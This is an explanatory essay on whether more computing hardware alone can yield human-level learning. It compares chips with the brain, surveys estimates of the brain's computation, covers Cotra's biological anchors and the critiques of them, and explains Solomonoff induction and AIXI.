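# Can more computing hardware alone produce human-level learning?

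## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) start from computer hardware. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic a human brain does each second, then extends the trend in computer chips to predict the year they will match it. Some versions count transistors instead of operations per second. The usual objection is that hardware does not learn by itself. A person can pick up a new concept from a handful of examples or one sentence of explanation, but a machine needs the right learning technique to do the same, however many chips it has.

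People on both sides use "learning" and "human-level" loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that looseness.

### What chips supply

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that moves between on (1) and off (0), according to *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A group of transistors can be wired to add or multiply two numbers, or to store a number for later. Transistors provide only operations and memory. From the 1960s until the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and chips became millions of times faster and more efficient.

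The usual unit of arithmetic in AI is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *Compute* means the total number of operations used to train or run a model. Rubin, a 2026 processor from the chip designer NVIDIA, trains models at up to 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and has up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory. Ten thousand of them running at that peak for a hundred days would do about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

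Transistor counts are only a loose guide to computing speed. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the 208 billion on its predecessor, Blackwell, but its peak training speed is 3.5 times as high. Much of the difference comes from chip design. AI chips run many calculations in parallel and use less precise numbers, so each calculation needs fewer transistors. CSET equates the gain from a chip a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor to 26 years of Moore's law. The count also depends on what it includes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists another 2.5 trillion transistors for Rubin's memory, about seven times the number on the processor. Forecasts based on transistor counts are therefore quite imprecise about computing speed, let alone about learning.

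### What a learning technique adds

The same chip can simulate a fluid or train a chatbot, depending on the program, and it gets better at a task only while it runs a program that makes it better. In most current AI, that program trains a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called *parameters*, or weights. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, stress that the units have no perceptual or cognitive abilities by themselves. Whatever the network can do comes from the pattern of connections. Even eight units, with each connection either present or absent, allow 2<sup>64</sup> patterns, about 18 quintillion.

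A *learning technique* is everything besides hardware that determines how a system finds a useful network in that space of possibilities. It has four parts.

The *network design*, or architecture, fixes which units can connect to which. The convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small feature detectors at every position in the picture, so a feature learned in one corner is detected everywhere. This design builds in a *prior*, an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data on a task and that narrows the answers it considers. The assumption suits vision because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. As Doerig and colleagues point out, it does not suit smell, so a network for smells needs other assumptions.

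The *training goal*, or objective, is the mathematical score that training tries to improve, such as the error on a set of labelled pictures.

The *update rule* determines how the parameters change after an error. This is hard because the rule must account for how much each parameter contributed to the error, and ResNet-50, a popular image network, has more than 23 million of them. The most widely used solution, backpropagation, works backwards through the network from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Each parameter then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

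The last item is the *source of experience*, such as photographs, text, a game or a teacher. Writers disagree on whether it is part of the technique. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, for instance, counts only the goal, the rule and the arrangement of units as the central components a designer specifies. For judging hardware forecasts, it seems better to treat the kind of experience as part of the technique and the amount as something that grows with compute. More chips let a developer process more text, but the system would still be learning from text rather than from conversation with a teacher.

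Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have all four parts. They read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the goal is to predict the next token, the experience is a huge body of human text, and backpropagation supplies the updates. Developers then usually add *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error in which attempts that score well become more likely. The chips and the network design can stay the same between these stages, but the goal and the experience change, and the resulting model behaves very differently.

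### Performing like a person and learning like one

"Human-level" can describe either performance or learning. *Human-level performance* means doing a task as well as a person, however the system acquired the skill. *Human-level learning* means acquiring new skills and concepts from about as little experience or explanation as a person needs, and retaining them.

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill should be separated from the ability to acquire it. An experimenter with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in prior knowledge, can produce any level of skill at a given task, he argues. The system's score is then little evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. People find this hard to accept because they are used to human skill, which does depend on a general ability to learn. Nobody is born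 knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays it well must have used that ability to learn it. A chess program's designers, by contrast, may have supplied only what it needs for chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, the range of tasks and how much each task differs from earlier ones. The part of this definition that comes up most often is *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

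Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties and defines learning as the ability to acquire knowledge, skills or understanding "through experience, study, or instruction". This definition sets no limit on the amount of experience, so a system that needed a million examples would still count as learning. The paper's test procedure does limit the examples given, because people and machines get the same instructions and the same worked examples. Machines are compared with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The paper also lists learning among the areas where existing tests have large gaps. This matters for the hardware question because most of the well-known scores measure performance rather than learning.

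The requirement to keep a skill calls for two more terms. Someone who learns the rules of a card game on Monday can still play it on Friday. A language model can often follow the rules of a new game as soon as they appear in its input, while its parameters stay unchanged. This is *in-context learning*, and by itself it does not preserve the skill once the text is gone. *Continual learning* means continuing to learn after deployment, with lasting gains and without losing old skills. Developers can partly achieve this with a *harness*, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, and acknowledge the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it.

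Performance still matters, because many people who forecast human-level AI care about what machines will be able to do. A machine that did every job well would satisfy them, even if its training had been extremely inefficient. So their forecast about performance could be right even if the objection about learning is also right.

### Learning from examples and learning by being told

To build a program that recognises zebras, engineers usually collect thousands of photographs, label each one "zebra" or "not zebra", and train a network on them. For each photograph, the network produces a score, the training program compares the score with the label, and the update rule shifts the parameters slightly. After enough rounds, the network sorts new photographs well. This is *pattern recognition*, which means sorting or predicting new cases by their similarity to many training examples.

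*Learning from communication* means acquiring a concept from an explanation or definition instead of from many examples. For example, a child knows horses but has never seen or heard of a zebra. An adult tells the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the next day at the zoo the child points to the right animal.

The two signals differ partly in how much information they carry. A label on a photograph gives the right answer for that photograph but leaves open which of its features mattered. The stripes might define a zebra, or the dry grass behind it might, and only more photographs can settle the matter. The adult's sentence identifies the relevant features directly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing made a similar point about teaching machines by reward and punishment. He observed that if a teacher has no other way to communicate,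 the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. Turing concluded that the machine needed a language in which it could take instructions.

But the sentence about the zebra works only because the child already has "horse" and "stripes". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad describes language as a way to "steal" categories by hearsay instead of earning them by slow trial and error. In *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, Harnad (2002) adds that some words must first get their meaning from categories that someone earned by trial and error. A related chapter with the same main title, *Symbol grounding and the origin of language*, reports that dictionaries have a core of more concrete words, which people learn earlier and by direct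 experience. Pattern recognition may therefore supply the pieces that an explanation combines, so the two should not be treated as rivals.

Computer scientists have used the zebra too. In *zero-shot learning*, a program must recognise a class without having seen training pictures of it, using other information such as a written description. *Zero-Shot Object Detection* (2018) tested a detector in this way on zebras, which it labelled cattle or horses. The detector relied on a numerical map that places related words close together, with "zebra" near "giraffe". It could adapt what it had for giraffes but could not work out that a zebra has stripes, stands lower and is built like a horse. *ZEST* (2020) gave programs full text descriptions of unseen classes, and two changes in how they processed the text were enough to beat all earlier reported results on two standard sets of bird pictures. Both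 systems are old and narrow, however, and current language models can take in a definition typed into their input, so the child's feat no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it once did.

### Three readings of the claim

The statement that hardware alone will not produce human-level learning can mean any of the following:

- **(A)** Chips without a suitable program do not learn.
- **(B)** More compute with today's technique will not reach human-level learning.
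- **(C)** More compute will not bring about the missing technique either.

Reading A is trivially true because idle processors learn nothing. No serious forecaster has thought otherwise. The evidence is about readings B and C.

To test B, researchers keep the design, goal, update rule and kind of experience fixed and increase the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training. They summarise the results in a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The meaning of "today's technique" changes over time, so a failure by an image classifier from 2012 would prove little about a language model from 2026.

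Reading C is about where techniques come from. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in technique that reach the same result with less compute. Researchers find many of these improvements by running experiments, which use chips. If cheap compute speeds up this search, or lets AI systems do part of it, hardware could lead indirectly to human-level learning even though B is true.

The objection is therefore a serious problem for a hardware forecast only if both B and C are true. If C is false, the forecast can survive, but its date becomes much harder to read off a chart.

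The argument is nearly as old as the computer, and optimists about hardware accepted reading A from the start. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that such a machine could imitate a learning machine, if one existed, given enough storage and speed and "suitable programming", and this last condition is reading A.

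Turing thought the hardware was the easier part. He put the brain's storage at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, guessed that 10<sup>9</sup> would be enough for a machine to pass as human in typed conversation, and noted that electronic parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". At a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working for fifty years might just finish, provided that they threw nothing away. As a faster way, Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would try one child-program after another and keep those that learned well. Turing expected this to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and choose what to change. He was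 already treating the technique as something people find by experiment, which is the issue in reading C.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, among the best-known hardware forecasters, made the same concession four decades later. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) extended Moore's law to predict a personal machine with the brain's speed by 2012 and its memory by 2019, but warned that raw speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". He thought the organisation of those resources mattered at least as much as their quantity, and that the machine would still have to be taught, as people are for a couple of decades. He expected the missing technique to come from research on the methods behind human abilities, some of which needed only faster computers, and from ever finer scans of the brain, whose design engineers could copy. He therefore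 accepted A but expected C to be false.

Evidence on B and C comes from comparisons of chips with the brain, mathematical theory, experiments that scale up a fixed technique, comparisons of human and machine learners, studies of learning from explanations, tests on unfamiliar tasks, and the record of what produced past progress in AI.

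## Chips compared with the brain

A forecaster can compare a chip with a brain by counting transistors and synapses, or by estimating how much arithmetic each does per second. By either measure, the largest machines of 2026 are far ahead of a single brain, which counts against the expectation that human-level learning would arrive along with the hardware.

### Transistors and synapses

In late 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which the owner lists 110,000 GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s. Both belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which has 208 billion transistors per processor according to NVIDIA, so 440,000 of them have about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> transistors in total.

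The human brain has around 85 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, according to *Interfacing Neural Network Components and Nucleic Acids*. Other common synapse counts go up to 150 trillion. At those counts, Colossus 2 has roughly 600 to 900 transistors for every synapse in one brain. The synapse count is uncertain because nobody counts synapses one at a time. Researchers multiply the average number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halve the product because each synapse joins two neurons. The results vary considerably between people, brain regions and counting methods, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome*. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.

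According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), a single cabinet of 72 Rubin processors has 220 trillion transistors. That is more than the usual estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain. Most of the transistors are in the memory chips.

A transistor and a synapse do different jobs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes what happens at a synapse. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down its output fibre to the synapse and lets in calcium. The calcium can trigger the release of chemical messengers, which cross a thin gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, raising or lowering its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons. A synapse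 therefore stores a graded value and applies it to each incoming signal, whereas a transistor is only on or off. A chip needs at least eight transistors to store a one-byte weight and many hundreds more to multiply by it.

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb grants that chips were approaching one transistor per neuron, but argues that a single neuron processes information in a far more complex way than a transistor or logic gate does.

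The comparison also understates what the chip can do. A transistor switches more than a billion times a second, while a synapse carries at most a few hundred signals in that time, so a chip can use one multiplying circuit for millions of simulated synapses in turn. These large errors in both directions make the ratio of parts almost useless for forecasting.

How a chip's energy use compares with the brain's depends heavily on what the chip imitates. *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems* estimates that simulating one synaptic event on traditional circuits takes about 900 picojoules, at least 9,000 times the 1 to 100 femtojoules used in the brain. AI chips avoid most of that energy use by only multiplying and adding, without simulating the biology. Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts to perform 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> low-precision (8-bit) operations per second,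 which works out to about 0.4 picojoules per operation. The central uncertainty in every estimate of the brain's speed is whether one multiplication is a fair substitute for a synaptic event.

### How many operations a brain performs

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. The retina's million output fibres signal edges and movements in patches of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per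 second.

Moravec checked his estimate in two ways. First, assuming one byte per synapse, the brain's memory comes to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which fits the ratio of memory to speed that computers had kept throughout their history. Second, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brain to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no independent way to measure the fraction. The scaling step is shaky too, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec also conceded that his figure allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. The estimate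 was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it assumed good software.

In 1992 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and about 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. A specialised neural computer of the day was 150 million times slower. He expected the gap to close in about twenty years because he thought each step of Moore's law would double both the number of computing elements and their speed. Total computing power would then quadruple with each step and grow a thousandfold every seven and a half years.

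Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

Carlsmith puts the most trust in the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling well enough to reproduce its performance. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a spike every one to ten seconds, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The functional method applies Moravec's approach to the retina and the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is computing. The limit method relies on Landauer's principle,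 which sets a physical minimum for the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second, which limits its useful arithmetic if each FLOP requires at least one erasure. Carlsmith only sketches the last method, which is based on the brain's communication bandwidth.

Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> is below 10%. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast, gives his range as 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>, which treats his best guess as a minimum.

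Some estimates of the brain's computing speed are higher. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, collected several estimates and found a median of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, as Anders Sandberg notes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). Sandberg was responding to an energy calculation that implied 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> or more. He argued against figures that high because graphics processors of the time could transcribe speech fairly well. Transcription is a small part of what a brain does, but the highest figures would make it only a hundred-billionth, which seems implausibly small.

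| Source | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | retina, scaled by size | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil | connections × rate | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Carlsmith | spikes through synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, best guess 10<sup>15</sup> |
| AI Impacts, in Sandberg | median of collected estimates | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | synaptic events, from the literature | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, central value 10<sup>16</sup> |

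More recent work has not narrowed the range of estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defers to Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> and notes that brains do no arithmetic on decimal numbers, so any figure is a translation of what they do into computer operations. Much of the spread comes from where researchers put the burden of proof. Some start from simple neuron models, which have had some success, and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biochemistry and ask for evidence that it can be ignored. Neither side has enough data to settle the question.

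### A lifetime of arithmetic

All of these figures describe the computation needed to run a system that already has an adult's knowledge. Training takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that used about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture and 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

One way to estimate the computation needed for training from biology is to treat growing up as the brain's training run. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a person's brain would do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 500 times as much. At its peak speed, Colossus 2 could do the brain's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about eight minutes.

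The largest training runs have probably used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, but this depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime comes to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Grok 4's training used about five times that. At the AI Impacts median, Grok 4's training used only half a lifetime's computation, and at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s it used 1/2,000 of a lifetime's.

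If chips now match the brain's computing power, a shortage of arithmetic no longer explains why machines need so much more experience than people to learn the same thing. The remaining explanations are that the human brain starts with useful structure from evolution, that its update rule gets more out of each experience, or that the experience itself is better, since a child acts in the world and has teachers. These are all differences in technique rather than hardware. More compute can still help, because a poor learner can become very good at a task with enough practice.

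### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast based on these numbers in a 2020 draft report. She forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Unlike the older charts of chip speed, her report estimates the cost of training.

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the techniques of 2020. She used several biological reference points, or anchors, and weighted them by her confidence in each. The *lifetime anchor* is the sum above, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The *evolution anchor* adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons appeared. She assumed a population of around 10<sup>21</sup> small animals, each using about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, over roughly a billion years, which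 comes to about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. This leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in. Her other anchors fall in between. One uses a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Three others assume a network that runs at about the brain's speed and use scaling laws to estimate its training compute, with different assumptions about how long a task it must carry out before it gets useful feedback. She gave these three about two thirds of the weight, the evolution anchor about 10% and the lifetime anchor about 5%.

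Evolution used trial and error, without any understanding, to produce the brain's way of learning. A developer with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP might do the same, so the evolution anchor is a rough estimate of how much computation a brute search would need to find the missing technique for human-level learning.

Cotra then let three things change over time. Hardware gets cheaper, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed, and companies spend more, up to around one percent of a large country's annual output. The forecast date is the year in which the falling cost meets the rising budget. In simplified form the cost *t* years after 2020 is

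C(t) = (R / F) × 2<sup>−t/h − t/p</sup>

where R is the FLOP required with 2020 techniques, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys in 2020, h is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the requirement, and p is the time in which the price of compute halves. Cotra's values for h and p were around two and a half years. For F, one can use Carlsmith's example of a $10,000 chip that does 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Over three years of constant use it delivers about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, ignoring electricity and idle time.

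On these assumptions, a lifetime of arithmetic cost about a million dollars in 2020, which a small company could afford. Evolution's total would have cost 10<sup>23</sup> dollars, roughly a billion times the world's annual output. With both halving times at two and a half years, the cost halves every fifteen months, so evolution's total would fall to $100 billion after forty halvings, or fifty years, in about 2070. Cotra put ceilings on both trends, which pushes the date later. Every factor of ten in the starting requirement shifts the date by about four years, so the lifetime and evolution anchors give dates about seventy years apart. Her blend of all the anchors gave a median of about 2050.

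### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, attacked this way of forecasting in an essay, calling it a trick that never works. He argued mainly that the brain's use of a resource doesn't constrain a machine built on other principles. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He thought the inference from operations per second had the same flaw, though they look more relevant than watts.

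Yudkowsky also objected to estimating the training compute from 2020 techniques. He argued that human-level AI would probably come from undiscovered techniques, which could reduce the compute required by an amount that could not be predicted from trends. He added that a similar calculation by Moravec in 1988 had put the arrival of human-level AI at about 2010. He nevertheless expected it sooner than Cotra's median date.

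Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were most useful as bounds on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that if somebody could afford more compute than all of evolution used, it would be surprising if nothing transformative came of it, whichever technique worked. Finding a better technique earlier would only bring the date forward. Carlsmith's report supports this reading, since he says his methods indicate amounts of compute that would be enough, not the smallest amount that would be.

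The reply seems right, but it concedes a lot. A loose upper bound is much less informative than a median year, and most readers remembered the median. The bound also assumes that people with that much compute would find a way to use it. Yudkowsky's point about unknown techniques doesn't challenge that assumption, but it undermines the median, which depends on how quickly known techniques improve. In 2022, Cotra revised her median to about 2040, partly because she came to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation.

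### Byrnes's inference from the same numbers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that a human-level AI could probably run at human speed on one gaming graphics card. He and the hardware forecasters draw opposite conclusions from low estimates of the brain's speed. High-end cards of the mid-2020s do about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, close to Moravec's figure for the brain.

He first distinguishes an algorithm from the hardware that runs it. Neurons are messy cells that have to stay alive, and evolution had to build its calculations out of proteins and ion channels. A chip that ran the same algorithm could skip most of the biochemistry. People also learn algebra, programming and how to fly aircraft, and evolution cannot have prepared the brain for any of these specifically. He concludes that the brain must have a general and fairly compact method of learning, which today's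 language models, needing thousands of chips to train, don't have. In his view, the hardware has been available for years but the technique is still missing.

If Byrnes is right, more chips would hardly matter, which is a stronger objection to hardware forecasts than the usual one. The weakest part of his case is memory. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, a brain holds 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, three or four thousand times what such a card can store, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes ten times as many. His argument therefore requires that most synapses hold little information that a program would have to keep. It also concerns only the most efficient route, so it leaves open whether an inefficient technique with a great deal of compute could reach human-level performance, or could help people find the efficient one.

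### How the dates fared

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power", and predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He was about right on speed, since the $10,000 chip in Carlsmith's example reached his figure of 10<sup>14</sup> by 2020. Kurzweil's dates for a personal machine, 2012 for speed and 2019 for memory, were both wrong. Even in data centres, no single processor passed his speed figure until Rubin in 2026, and Rubin's memory can hold only about 1/350 of the 10<sup>14</sup> values he had in mind, at one byte per value. His error was to assume that speed and the number of elements would both keep doubling.

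Whether intelligence arrived along with the hardware depends on whether intelligence means performance or learning. AI now does work that only experts could do a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Yet when Epoch AI tested six leading models in November on tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees. A forecaster who cared about performance could fairly call the 2020s a good guess. The case for learning is much weaker. Even a match in date would be poor evidence that the hardware was the cause, since techniques were changing throughout.

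Cotra's inputs can already be checked, though her median date is still too far away to test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. That is a halving time of under eight months, whereas Cotra assumed years. Using this rate in the simplified formula, with the price trend unchanged, moves the evolution anchor's date from about 2070 to about 2040. The result is fragile because it extends a rate measured on language models across many orders of magnitude. Still, changing one input moved the date by thirty years, so a forecast that seems to be about hardware depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

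Compute has also grown much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. It also reports that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Growth in new capacity across the industry has slowed. Epoch AI found that chips sold each quarter added about 2.5 times as much computing power as a year earlier, compared with roughly six times in 2023. The total stock of computing power tripled in 2025.

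Much of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No one could have predicted that increase from transistor trends, and spending cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, each have more power capacity than the average demand of the city of San Diego. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would still take about twenty years to reach the evolution anchor, and at 2.5-fold a year it would take about thirty-six.

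### Capacity without a program

Estimates of the brain's speed can support the claim that a machine has enough capacity for human-level learning. They rest on one working example, the human brain, which shows that some process of that size can learn as people do, but they do not identify that process. Even the capacity claim is partial, because Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, and a machine can run short of either long before it runs short of arithmetic speed. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

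Kurzweil proposed copying the missing program from the brain, but the record of such efforts is discouraging. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, and any laptop can do more than enough arithmetic to run a network of that size. As of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of how they respond and how the connections change.

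Better recordings might not be enough either. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of their field on a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, where they could observe and alter every part. Carlsmith reports that they found interesting structure in the data, but their analysis did not meaningfully describe how the processor handles information. Machine learning avoids this difficulty by using compute and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. How far that can go depends on what a learning procedure could achieve with unlimited compute.

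## What theory says about unlimited computing power

Mathematicians have worked out how well a learner could do with unlimited computing power. The best-known answer can be written in a few lines, and it is the strongest theoretical argument that computing power alone is enough for human-level learning.

### Predicting with every possible program

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It turns every learning problem into a string of 0s and 1s that the learner has to continue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) puts concept learning in this form by writing out each example followed by its label, adding a new example at the end, and asking which label comes next.

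The method starts from a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and considers every program that could run on it. A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the learner discards every program whose output conflicts with them. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025),

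M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with the data x. The predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1) / M(x).

Suppose the data consist of 01 repeated five hundred times. A program that prints 01 forever fits them. So does a program that prints 01 five hundred times and then switches to zeros, but it has to store the number 500 and the switch. If that takes twenty extra bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the first one's weight, so the method confidently predicts that 01 will keep repeating.

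The method also learns fast. Suppose that the shortest program for the true pattern has 100 bits. That program starts with a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> and survives every check, while the weights of all programs add up to no more than 1. Whenever the method puts most of its weight on the wrong next bit, it then discards more than half of the remaining weight. After 100 such mistakes, no more than the true program's own weight could remain, so the method cannot make a 101st, however long the data run. Rathmanner and Hutter give a closely related bound. They show that the probability the method fails to assign to the right answers, added up over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program. For 100 bits, that is about 69.

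Solomonoff's method only predicts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Marcus Hutter extended it to a learner that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It discards the environments that conflict with its history and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that provides useful information raises the reward expected later. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward over all computable environments under that weighting, though another agent can do better in a particular one.

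An infinitely fast machine would still need a technique, but people have already written down a very small one, which is to try every program and prefer the short ones. Hutter thought infinite compute would make perfect chess trivial, since the rules define the game completely and a machine could try every line of play, but that it would not make AI trivial by itself. He argued that driving a car, for example, is hard even to state precisely as a problem, and he offered AIXI as a way to state such problems.

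### The cost of trying every program

No real machine can carry out the full recipe, because some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can identify all of them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no predictor a computer can run will learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing each bit accordingly, but the predictor never learns it. A learner that eventually learns every computable pattern therefore needs literally infinite compute, not just a very large amount.

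Hutter also described a version that a computer could run. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most time *t* per step, and each of its own steps takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> time. He expected a direct implementation to work, at best, on toy problems.

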